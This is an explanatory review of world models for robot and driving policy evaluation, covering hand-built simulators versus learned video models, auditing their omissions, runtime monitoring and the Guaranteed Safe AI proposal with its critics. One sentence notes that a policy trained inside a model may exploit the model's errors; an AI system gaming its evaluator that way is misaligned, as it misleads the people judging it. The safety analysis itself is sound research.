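In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran four policies on real robot arms, in the video model Ctrl-World, and in their own hand-built simulator, also called PolaRiS. The simulator produces realistic images from video scans of a real room and calculates the physics with Isaac Sim. Across six real scenes, its results had an average correlation of 0.9 with the real ones, and 0.81 in the worst scene. Ctrl-World's videos often showed false events when the robot touched an object, which made them hard to score. Its results also clearly misordered the policies, with a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.22 on a scale where full task completion counts as 1.

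PolaRiS, however, could not accurately rank the original policies, because their simulated results correlated too weakly with their real ones. Jain and colleagues therefore trained each policy further on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, so the policy tested in the simulator was a slightly altered copy of the original. To find out why this was necessary, they had policies control a real robot while receiving simulated images. The results indicated that the main problem was the simulator's appearance, such as slightly wrong lighting and missing shadows, rather than its physics. All six scenes used rigid objects, which suit a hand-built simulator.

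Realistic images explain at most part of PolaRiS's advantage over older simulators. Versions of PolaRiS with plainer images still ranked the policies reasonably well once the policies had trained on them. In LIBERO, an older benchmark whose scenes don't copy the real ones, nearly all the policies succeeded in 90% to 95% of trials, although their real-world performance ranged from poor to good.

Video models did better in two other comparisons. *RLVR-World* (2025) tested four versions of a Google robot policy on opening and closing drawers, using video models and hand-built simulators from SIMPLER, a project that matches simulated scenes to real ones partly by pasting in photographs of the background. Success rates in the video models were closer to the real ones. *WorldEval* (2025) compared a video model with a simulator that used SIMPLER's techniques to resemble the real scene. The video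 model ranked the policies better, and its results correlated more strongly with real ones.

The results conflict partly because the simulators differ so much. SIMPLER's pasted backgrounds don't work for a camera that moves with the robot's hand, which many recent policies rely on. PolaRiS reconstructs the whole scene in three dimensions, so it can generate that view. The drawer tests also included only six closely related tasks, whereas Jain and colleagues ran Ctrl-World in more varied scenes. They acknowledge that video models have done well in narrower settings.

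### Why one video model can score 0.99 and still misrank policies

In another test, Ctrl-World did best of six video models. *BWM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.986 between policies' success rates in Ctrl-World and in the RoboTwin simulator, compared with 0.483 for Cosmos-Predict 2.5. The reference was a simulator, though, and the five policies were versions of a single policy deliberately made to differ in skill, which makes them easier to rank than policies of similar quality.

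*AnyRank* (2026) compares Ctrl-World's scores for seven policies with results from RoboArena, a large benchmark of real robot trials. The correlation was high, but only because one policy, PG-Bin, was included. Among the other six, Ctrl-World's scores gave little indication of which performed better.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose six policies really succeed 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60% of the time, and a model predicts 56, 58, 60, 50, 52 and 54%, in the same order. The correlation is −0.54, so the model would mislead anyone choosing among them. Adding a seventh policy with real and predicted success rates of 5% raises the correlation to 0.95.

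The weak ranking in *AnyRank* may not be due entirely to the model. Twenty separate real trials per policy did not rank the other six policies well either. With 20 trials and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone produces a typical error of 11 percentage points, enough to reorder similar policies.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) generated 4,186 videos of eight policies and found a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. The rank correlation, which a single very weak policy can't inflate in the same way, was 0.970, about what you would get by swapping one pair of neighbouring policies in the ranking. Video models can therefore rank policies well across many real scenes, given enough trials.

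The correlation also depends on how the videos were scored. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, scored each video from 0 to 5. Jeon and colleagues instructed it to give credit for progress made before the video became physically inconsistent, so if an object vanished just after the robot had picked it up, the policy still got credit for the pick-up. Scoring only success or failure lowered the rank correlation to 0.922. Partial credit is sensible for ranking policies, but it means that a high correlation doesn't show that the video model predicts what happens after contact. In one of their examples, a policy fails both in reality and in the video model because it reaches for the wrong object. A video model can predict this failure if it moves the arm correctly, even if it's poor at predicting how objects move.

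The way a model receives the robot's actions can also change how it ranks policies. *OSCAR* (2026) tested three ways of encoding actions with seven RoboArena policies. A compact code learned by a network gave a correlation of 0.867 but a rank correlation of only 0.643. Drawing the robot's skeleton in the image worked best. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven video models and similarly found that following the actions correctly over a long rollout mattered more than producing realistic images. Its benchmark pairs generated videos with real attempts, both successful and failed. However, its four-level score doesn't distinguish false successes from false failures, so it can't show whether a model is too optimistic.

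All these correlations cover only the policies that researchers tested. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits the model's errors. A policy trained inside the model is especially likely to do both.

### Too optimistic or too pessimistic?

If survivorship bias were the only influence, video models would always predict too much success. *DreamTrue* (2026) provides a fairly pure example of this bias. Four policies supplied 240 sequences of actions, and people compared the generated outcomes with those in RoboTwin. For the baseline video model, the fitted line was

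$$\hat p = 0.919\,p + 0.087.$$

By the earlier formula, the model showed about 9% of failures as successes and almost no successes as failures. The errors were most visible for policies that rarely succeeded, because the model showed completed tasks after failed grasps. Training on alternative actions reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and nearly removed the overall bias.

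A video model's errors can also make a policy fail when the policy reacts to the generated images. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares a video model's predictions of success with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The model ranked eight policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. The team reports that contact with small objects remains difficult to simulate. In one generated video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

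Other video models overestimated performance even when the policy could react. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies tended to score slightly higher in the model than in reality, with starting positions within the model's training range. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that two video models made three tasks easier than they really were, based on only five real trials for each policy and task.

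A finding in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) may reconcile these results. The video model underrated policies whose actions resembled its training data and overrated those whose actions did not. Familiar actions usually succeed, so the model has few real failures to turn into successes, and most of its errors lower the score. Unfamiliar actions fail more often, so the model has more chances to show a false success. For example, if the model turns 10% of real failures into successes ($a$) and 30% of real successes into failures ($b$), it overrates every policy whose real success rate is below 25% and underrates every policy above it.

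Scoring can introduce a bias too. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a classifier checks every generated image, and an attempt counts as a success if even one of its images is classified as a success. If the classifier wrongly accepts one image in a thousand, and its errors are independent, 18% of failed attempts with 200 images would count as successes. Errors in neighbouring images tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower.

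Hand-built simulators don't consistently underestimate or overestimate success either. In the two *SimFoundry* tasks, policies succeeded far less often in simulation than in reality. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a low-cost robot arm, every policy did 9 to 31 percentage points better in simulation than in reality. Of the paired attempts with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. One policy put an object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot could easily push it out of place. The simulation also made many of the larger objects too small.

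A wrong parameter for the bin produced the same kind of false success that researchers find in video models. Unrealistic images can have the opposite effect, because a policy that would work with a real camera may fail on them. Whether a hand-built simulator overestimates or underestimates a policy therefore depends on which of the simulator's faults matters most for that policy and task.

A simulator can help engineers decide when to stop training even if its success rates don't match the real ones. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a hand-built simulator for rope and soft toys, with physical parameters fitted to data. In one toy-packing test, the success rate peaked after 5,000 training steps and had fallen sharply by step 7,000, both in the simulator and in reality. For some other policies, the simulated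 and real success rates differed but followed the same trend.

### Scenes outside the training range

The Gemini Robotics Team ran the best test of a video model in unfamiliar scenes. The team used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys and new objects to pictures of the robot's workspace, then built the same scenes in reality. For the team's strongest policy, the video model correctly predicted that nearby soft toys would lower the success rate least and a new object to handle would lower it most, with a new background in between. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across the conditions was 0.86. The videos also showed one reason the policy failed, which was that it often reached for a familiar object when asked to pick up an unfamiliar one.

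This is an advantage over a hand-built simulator, which would need a three-dimensional model of each new object. But most of the changes affected what the policy saw, not how objects moved. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a video model can show how a policy reacts to an unfamiliar scene, but it provides little evidence about unfamiliar physics, such as a slippery handle or a bag that tears. When the task involved a new object, all the policies did so badly that it was hard to rank them.

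Jeon and colleagues also edited their starting images to look like spacecraft, mines and nuclear facilities. The policy scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. But the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms, and nobody ran the policies in a real spacecraft. The result shows that new surroundings hardly changed the ranking in the model, but not that the ranking would stay the same in orbit, where a dropped object floats.

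The video model in *WorldEval* handled unusual actions poorly. When a real robot unexpectedly raised both arms, the model couldn't generate a meaningful video of the movement. *WorldEval* proposes using such breakdowns to detect unsafe policies. They could warn of danger, but the video wouldn't show what the arms would hit. A hand-built simulator can calculate the path of the arms because the geometry of the joints applies to every movement. It can also predict a collision if someone has put the obstacle in the scene.

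### The errors side by side

The table covers the comparisons in which both kinds of model faced the same events.

| Test | Hand-built model | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Real cube tosses | Less accurate motion, even in highly engineered simulators | More accurate after 8 to 16 tosses, but tested only on similar ones |
| Real objects pushed on a flat surface | Less accurate, probably because of missing torsional friction and sensitivity to tracking errors | More accurate, but tested only on the same equipment |
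| Real robot of rods and cables | Less accurate motion | More accurate, even with part of the state missing |
| Simulated cube tosses | Position error grew with bounciness | Moving cubes sank into each other |
| Four policies in six real scenes | Wrong lighting and shadows, which misled policies until they trained on simulated images | Invented events during contact and misranked policies |
| Four policies opening and closing drawers | Success rates further from reality | Success rates closer to reality |
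| Policies in a real scene and its simulated copy | Poorer ranking | Better ranking, but no meaningful video of an unsafe movement |

Hand-built models mostly erred because a rule, a number or an image was slightly wrong throughout a task, while learned models mostly erred in situations their training data rarely covered. Contact doesn't fit this pattern, since graph networks predicted it better than physics engines did and Ctrl-World predicted it worse, though both are learned. A graph network receives the exact position of every object and trains on recordings that mainly show collisions. Ctrl-World, a video model, has to identify the objects from pixels, and its training recordings contain few failed grasps. The input and the data therefore matter at least as much as whether people wrote the rules.

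The results also depend on who ran the test. In all six comparisons with real recordings, the researchers had developed the better model themselves. They may have chosen tasks that suited it or spent more time tuning it. Guo and colleagues compared existing methods instead, and neither the fitted engine nor the graph network was best throughout.

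## Which kind of omission is easier to find in an audit?

An audit is a systematic search for what a world model leaves out. An auditor can read the model, examine the data behind it, test it or monitor it in use. All of these work to some extent on both kinds of model, but reading reveals much more about a hand-built model than about a learned one. The training data are often the best guide to what a learned model will miss.

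### Reading the rules

A hand-built model comes with a list of its variables and rules. An auditor who suspects that a simulated drawer has no catch can check by searching the file for a rule that holds the drawer shut. But the list can be misleading. A simulator without a rule for twisting friction still produces some if a foot touches the ground at several points, and a number labelled "friction" may partly make up for other missing effects, as it did in the cube tosses.

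According to *Physical AI*, engineers can usually trace a physics engine's error to a cause, whereas a learned model's errors are spread across its weights. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of such tracing. In the RoboTwin simulator, robots often placed an object correctly in a container, and the object then shot out. In one run, a can that a robot had just released in a basket went from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step.

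Zhou and colleagues recorded every step, replayed the runs exactly and changed one setting at a time. They found that PhysX, the engine underneath RoboTwin, calculated an overlap of about 2 centimetres between the can and the basket wall when the two were typically 1.5 centimetres apart. The cause was a fixed threshold in PhysX's distance calculation, which treats any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as having no area. Small pieces of a thin wall fall below that limit. A smaller threshold, taken from a newer version of PhysX, cut the number of affected runs of RoboTwin's own scripted demonstration from 18 to 1. This error added a collision rather than omitting one, but engineers can trace an omission in the same way.

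In *RoboBuilder* (2026), AI agents designed small robots from snap-together parts in a MuJoCo simulation that had real omissions. The researchers built the 15 designs that passed in simulation, and none of them crossed the real course in 44 tries. The tyres gripped less than in the simulation, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears lifted out of mesh. An agent then asked for simple bench tests, one of which showed that a friction pin holds 4.5 newton-millimetres, not the assumed 24.5. Once the engineers knew what was missing, they could name it, measure it and add it to the simulator, which then predicted 9 of 10 validation runs.

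In both cases, though, a visible failure started the search. Neither team found the fault by reading the simulator from beginning to end.

### What is readable in a learned model

Nobody can search a network's weights for a catch, but its inputs and training code are readable and can reveal some omissions. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines the learned model of the ANYmal robot discussed earlier, whose ensemble was overconfident. The model's state is 45 numbers, such as the robot's velocity and joint angles. It has no camera or terrain input, so it can't predict a step in the robot's path, whatever its weights are.

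The training code contained a subtler fault. For each quantity, the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which should represent random variation in the robot's motion. Training draws a random value from this prediction and penalises its squared distance from the recorded value $y$. If $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon - y)^2\big] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

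The training loss is smallest when $\sigma$, the network's estimate of the noise, is zero. This is true however noisy the robot is, so the network learns to leave the noise out. An auditor can predict this omission from the loss formula alone. In the released model, $\sigma$ was 1,827 times smaller than the actual error one step ahead. The omission did little harm here because the policy's training never used $\sigma$, but the original developers had taken the small value as a sign that the robot has little noise.

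### Searching a network for physics

Researchers have also used *probes* to look for physical quantities inside networks. They feed a network videos whose physics they know, record its internal activations, and fit a simple formula that predicts, say, an object's speed from those activations. If the formula also works on new videos, the activations contain information about speed. If probes could list everything a network represents, written models would lose much of their advantage in an audit.

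In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) gave three video generators simulated clips of rolling, colliding and flying balls, and used probes to read speed, direction, momentum and gravity from the activations. The gravity result is the most impressive because no single image contains gravity. From one time slice of the activations, the probes explained 41% to 81% of the variation in gravity, compared with 7% to 12% from the network's compressed video input. Kneifl and colleagues also pushed the activations along the probe's direction for rolling right, and some balls that would have rolled left then rolled right, so the networks use at least the information about direction.

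The evidence from other models is mixed. *RigidBench* (2026) also probed a version of Wan, one of these three generators, and found that position and contact were easy to read but velocity was only weakly readable. The two studies used different scenes and grouped the activations differently, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, trained probes to recognise physically impossible videos. Probes on the best of their three generators were 81% accurate, where guessing gives 50%, even though such generators produce videos that break the same physical laws.

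That last result points to a limit of probing. A probe measures what a formula can extract from a network, which may not be what the network uses (*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, 2026). In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten video generators an image and a prompt that stated the strength of gravity, then searched for the value that best explained the motion in the generated video. The recovered values barely followed the prompts, with rank correlations between −0.13 and 0.16, against 0.77 for physically correct videos. When one prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, the generated objects fell at 11.8. The models may ignore numbers in prompts, which would be a different fault from not representing gravity. Either way, an engineer who set gravity to the Moon's value in such a model would get the wrong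 prediction, even if a probe of the model had succeeded.

Networks may also represent physics in a less organised way than a physics engine does. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues studied networks that analyse videos without generating them in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026). To change a network's representation of the direction of motion, they had to adjust dozens of dimensions at once. The part of the activations that encoded direction also had almost nothing in common with the part that separated possible from impossible events. In a physics engine, both would depend on the same velocity variable.

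The main problem for an audit is that a failed probe doesn't prove a quantity is absent, because the network may encode it in a form the probe can't read. A successful probe covers only the quantity somebody thought to look for. Kneifl and colleagues did not test friction, bounciness, stiffness or viscosity, the quantities a robot handling a peach depends on most. The contrast that *Physical AI* draws therefore holds up, but it isn't absolute, because auditors can find some physics in the weights even though they can't yet confirm from the weights that something is missing.

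### Counting what the recordings contain

An auditor can often predict what a learned model will leave out by counting events in its training data, before anyone trains or tests the model. If 1 manoeuvre in 10,000 ends in a crash, a log of 10,000 manoeuvres has a 37% chance of containing no crashes.

Singh did such a count for the one recording that ANYmal's developers released with their model. It has 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of simulated walking. No row is marked as a fall, and a thigh touches the ground in just one. The robot trots on flat ground throughout, at about 20 commanded speeds and turning rates. A model trained on this file should therefore be unreliable about falls, other gaits and slopes. Singh trained many models on it from scratch, and every policy trained inside one of them fell or stood still when he ran it in a separate physics simulator. That fits the prediction but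 doesn't prove it, because the file's small size could also explain the failures. The developers report training on 6 million transitions, about 750 times as many as Singh used.

A zero in the data can mean that an event never happened or that nobody recorded it. The file's column for marking the end of an episode contains only zeros, although the recording consists of ten episodes. The almost complete lack of thigh contact is better evidence than the missing fall marks, because it comes from a separate measurement.

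A count of zero is a strong warning that the model leaves the event out, though it isn't conclusive, because the network may have learned about the event elsewhere, for example from internet video. A high count is only weak reassurance. The AgiBot recordings included many failed and clumsy attempts, and the video models trained on them still got many outcomes wrong. The auditor also needs access to the training data. No released file records which rows ANYmal's developers used to train their own model, so nobody outside the team can do this count for it.

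In a hand-built model, the data matter only for the parameters that engineers fitted to them. An auditor can check whether the recordings contain enough information to estimate each one. For example, friction can be estimated from recordings of sliding cubes, but not from recordings of a robot whose feet never slip. However, the auditor can't tell from the recordings which rules the engineers forgot to write.

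### How many tests are enough?

An auditor can test a model without access to its rules, weights or training data by comparing its predictions with what happens and counting the misses. Rare events require a very large number of tests.

Suppose a model misses a dangerous event in a share $p$ of cases, and the auditor runs $n$ independent tests. The chance of seeing no miss is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result satisfies

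$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tests without a miss, the auditor can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Fifty clean tests rule out only miss rates above about 6%.

To establish a miss rate below one in a million, the auditor needs 3 million tests without a miss, or about 4.7 million tests if there is one miss. The neutral driving model from Wisconsin takes 23 seconds per video, so one machine would need about two years and two months to generate 3 million predictions, and each would still need a real outcome for comparison. A model with a true miss rate of exactly one in a million would usually fail, because it has only a 5% chance of getting through 3 million tests without a miss. To have a 90% chance, a model would need a true miss rate of about one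 in 28 million.

The tests also have to be independent. The ANYmal recording contains about 6,000 stretches long enough for a 368-step test, but they overlap, and neighbouring stretches share nearly all their data. Singh counts only stretches that don't overlap, of which there are 20. Twenty clean results are consistent with a miss rate of up to 14%, whereas counting 6,000 clean results as independent would give a bound of 0.05% by the rule of three.

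Random testing tends to expose a hand-built model's faults sooner than a learned model's. A few dozen tosses reveal a wrong friction coefficient, but random tests rarely reach the unusual situations in which learned models mostly err. Hand-built models can also have rare faults, as when Waymo mispredicted the motion of a pickup being towed backwards.

A clean result also applies only to the version that the auditor tested. Retraining a learned model can change every weight, so the auditor has to start testing again. After editing one rule in a hand-built model, an engineer can argue that the other rules still behave as before. That argument isn't conclusive, because rules interact, but it gives the auditor a starting point.

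Even a thorough test may measure the wrong thing. Singh compared models trained on their own predictions with models trained only to predict one step from recorded states. The one-step models had 10% less error than the others after one step but five times as much after 368 steps. He also trained 18 copies of the released model a little further on data from his physics simulator. All 18 predicted the simulator's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk.

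### Running one test in two simulators

Collecting real outcomes is expensive, so researchers sometimes compare one simulator with another. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compares two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by testing a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The researchers built the same simple scene in both, with a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program varied the speeds and the pedestrian's path to find dangerous cases. They counted a case as unsafe if it ended in a collision or near miss and the system had not detected the pedestrian.

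The search in PreScan found 229 unsafe cases, of which only 78 (34%) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of the others, the car and the pedestrian did not come close to each other in Pro-SiVIC. Agreement was much better in the other direction, with 212 of the 236 unsafe cases from Pro-SiVIC (90%) also unsafe in PreScan. An engineer who used only PreScan would have spent much of their time on failures that Pro-SiVIC did not reproduce. Some of the disagreement may come from the set-up. The two simulated pedestrians wore different clothes and ran differently, and Pro-SiVIC's connection to the warning system lost about a fifth of its messages. The researchers tried to offset this loss by repeating each case 20 times.

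Later work found similar disagreements in lane keeping. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same driving network on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. On average, 47% of the failures found by searching in one simulator also occurred in the others. When the search used two simulators at once and favoured cases on which they agreed, the share rose to 70%. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), two general simulators together predicted failures in a digital twin, a simulator matched to a particular vehicle, better than either did alone, which gives some reason to trust such agreement.

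Sorokin and colleagues wanted to find faults in the driving network, so they treated a failure that appears in only one simulator as invalid. Someone auditing the simulators should start with those failures. If a car skids in one simulator and not in the other, at least one of them is wrong about the tyres or the road, and the auditor can compare the two sets of rules to find out why.

Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence because they can share an omission, as Drake and MuJoCo probably did with the twisting of Cassie's feet. *GAUGE* (2026) compared several physics engines with real measurements and found that none was best for every material. For soft solid objects, even the best engine's error was about ten times the variation between repeated real trials. Comparing the engines only with each other could miss much of that error. Learned models trained on the same recordings, including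 ensembles, have the same problem.

Automated testing can also find faults without a second simulator. *PHYFU* (2023) describes a program that generates unusual inputs for physics engines and looks for incorrect results. The program found the most faults in scenes of simple balls, where more than a thousand inputs produced errors. Although the engines' rules were readable, finding these errors took a program that tried many inputs.

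### Monitoring a written model

Some omissions will survive every check before release, so engineers also monitor models in use. For hand-built models, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains a method called ModelPlex. Engineers first write a model $\alpha$ of one cycle of the machine and its surroundings, and prove that

$$A \rightarrow [\alpha^*]\,S.$$

In words, if the assumptions $A$ hold at the start, the safety condition $S$ holds after any number of cycles. This is a proof about the model, and it protects the real machine only as far as the model fits reality. ModelPlex therefore turns the same model into a check that runs during operation:

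$$\langle\alpha\rangle\,(x^+ = x).$$

The check passes if at least one possible run of $\alpha$ leads from the previous measured state to the new one, $x^+$. If no run does, the real system has done something the model doesn't allow, and a fallback such as an emergency stop can take over. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives the central theorem, which guarantees that the derived check preserves the safety the engineers proved. It also extends the method to machines that can't observe their whole state.

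The check can detect an omission that nobody has named if it affects something the model does represent. Suppose a car's model assumes that braking slows the car by at least 6 metres per second squared and has no variable for ice. At 20 metres per second, the model predicts that the car can stop within 33 metres, so the car starts braking 34 metres from an obstacle. On ice, it slows by only 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, its speed has dropped by 0.2 metres per second instead of at least 0.6, and the check fails. This reveals the omission, but the car needs 98 metres to stop and has only 32 left. An emergency stop would not help, because it relies on the same brakes.

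### Monitoring a learned model

The ModelPlex check needs a statement of which next states are possible. Most video models produce one future and no such statement, so researchers try to make them estimate their own errors. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network to a robot video model. For each patch of the generated video, in compressed form, the network predicts the probability $\hat q$ that the patch is accurate, meaning within a chosen distance of the truth. One version trains on the Brier score, $(\hat q - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the patch was accurate and 0 if not. If a patch is accurate 70% of the time, the average penalty is lowest at $\hat q = 0.7$.

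On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the estimates were well *calibrated*, meaning that patches given 90% confidence were accurate about 90% of the time. In one generated video, a green object appeared from nowhere in the gripper, and the confidence map marked that region as doubtful. Across whole videos, confidence was less closely related to error, with a correlation of −0.37 for the version with a single fixed error threshold and −0.17 for the version that accepts any threshold.

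Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 real robot runs in unfamiliar conditions, such as new lighting, clutter or a towel on the gripper. The maps still highlighted doubtful regions in the published examples, although the theoretical guarantee covers only conditions like those in training. Most of these changes affected how the scene looked, and the researchers chose gripper attachments that would not noticeably alter the robot's movements. The experiment, like the Gemini team's, therefore provides little evidence about unfamiliar physics.

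A well-calibrated model can also have a serious omission. The driving model that predicts a safe pass every time is right in 9,999 of 10,000 manoeuvres. If it assigns 99.99% confidence to each prediction, it is perfectly calibrated but gives no warning of any crash.

Singh tested whether any internal signal could detect when, during a rollout, the ANYmal model's prediction becomes worse than assuming that nothing changes. One signal was whether the predicted joint angles were consistent with the predicted joint speeds. This ranked whole models well, and its correlation with their error at 100 steps was 0.95. But a combined score based on such physical relations picked the worse of two steps only 54% of the time, which is no better than chance given the uncertainty. Another signal did worse than counting how many steps had passed.

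During operation, a monitor can also compare a learned model's predictions with new measurements, as it can with a written model's. It needs a realistic margin of error to tell a surprise from ordinary inaccuracy. The ANYmal ensemble's margins were far too narrow, so a monitor using them would raise alarms almost constantly. Singh widened them with a separate factor for each rollout length. This mostly fixed the typical margins, but at 100 steps, 16% of outcomes still fell outside a range that should have excluded only 5%.

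### Does anyone read the whole simulator?

Readable rules may help auditors less in practice than in principle. An auditor who reads a simulator finds only what they think to look for, so they won't notice that a catch is missing unless they already have one in mind. Large simulators also contain so much code that few people read all of it. The cases above support this objection. The PhysX threshold was a single number in a widely used engine, and Zhou and colleagues found it because cans flew out of baskets. Nobody wrote down that the snap-together robots' joints pull apart until the robots had failed 44 times.

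Auditors of learned models also have to think of friction before they can probe for it, and of falls before they can count them. Random tests and monitoring can reveal unsuspected omissions in both kinds of model. Readable rules make a suspicion easier to check, and auditors don't have to rely on imagination to form one. They can list hazards from accident reports, operators and repair records, then check the rules for each one. Uber's operators regularly met pedestrians away from crosswalks, so a reader with that item on a list could have found the missing goal before the crash in Tempe. For a learned model, each item requires an experiment, and finding no failures only puts an upper limit on how often the model fails.

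Thorpe and colleagues want to extend this advantage to models with learned parts. They propose assembling a world model for each question from separate components, some written and some learned, so that an auditor can check whether it represents the variables the answer depends on. They give a few examples, such as estimating a liquid's viscosity before a robot pours it. Choosing the right components automatically is still an unsolved problem, and the chosen list of variables can be incomplete.

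The objection therefore weakens the claim that hand-built omissions are easier to discover, but not the claim that they are easier to confirm and trace. When someone already suspects an omission, searching a hand-built model's rules may take minutes, while a learned model needs a series of tests. When nobody suspects it, neither kind of model has a clear advantage. Auditors can still predict that a learned model is likely to be wrong about whatever its recordings lack. A hand-built model offers no comparable clue, because engineers can forget a common event as easily as a rare one.

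## What does the difference mean for safety?

Suppose engineers show that a car avoids every collision in a simulator. To conclude that it will also avoid them on the road, they have to assume the road behaves as the simulator predicts. More simulated miles, or even a mathematical proof about the simulated car, don't support that assumption. If the simulator contains no pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, the proof doesn't cover them.

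Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put a number on this dependence. If a model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

At ten steps a second, 100 seconds of driving is 1,000 steps. With an error rate $\varepsilon$ of one in 10,000, the formula guarantees safety with a probability of only about 90%. The real figure may be much better, because many errors are harmless. But guaranteeing a risk below one in a million on the same drive requires an $\varepsilon$ of about one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 3 billion steps without an error, or nine and a half years of continuous driving by one car.

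Waymo's fleet of 4,488 cars could record that many steps in under 19 hours. The obstacle is instead that neighbouring steps are nearly identical and ordinary trips contain few of the situations in which a model is likely to be wrong.

### A guarantee relative to a model

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous AI systems to provide quantitative guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They argue that tests alone can't provide these guarantees, and they compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

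Their proposal adds a *safety specification* and a *verifier* to a world model. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example that a moving car never touches a pedestrian. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model has to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification.

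The AI system can remain unreadable because the verifier can check each action it plans. Trust in the system therefore depends entirely on the world model and the specification, so the kind of world model matters a great deal. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
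| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking whether it takes existing scientific models seriously enough |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-generated, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

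Video models such as Vista and DreamDojo belong at Level 1. So does one graph network, even though it predicts the motion of tossed cubes better than a physics engine, because greater accuracy doesn't make a network easier to read. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models at Level 4 or 5, which is too high for most existing simulators. Bullet's fitted friction of 0.36 and the threshold that made PhysX throw cans out of baskets don't follow from any physical law. A simulator whose rules experts had read in full would fit better at Level 3.

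The paper accepts that people may be unable to write adequate models of very complex systems, such as an economy. It suggests, among other things, having language models write the simulator as a program. Experts could then check the program for missing rules, as they would with a hand-built simulator, even though a language model chose the variables. The program could still lack a drawer catch if the language model left it out and no expert thought to add it.

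### Can anyone write an adequate model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the physical world. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers used a formal tool to check that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. But they had no proof that the landing would succeed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions.

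He also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. To predict exactly how a new virus affects a person, a simulator would have to include the whole body, with some 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with an explicit world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather list the possible dangers and examine each one directly.

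Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She says a model can be vague as long as it is *sound*, meaning that all its predictions are true. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

The same idea would help the car on ice. A model that assumes braking of at least 6 metres per second squared is false there, while one that assumes at least 2 is true on both ice and dry road. But unless the car can reliably tell when the road is dry, the cautious model requires it to allow 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second in all weather, instead of 33.

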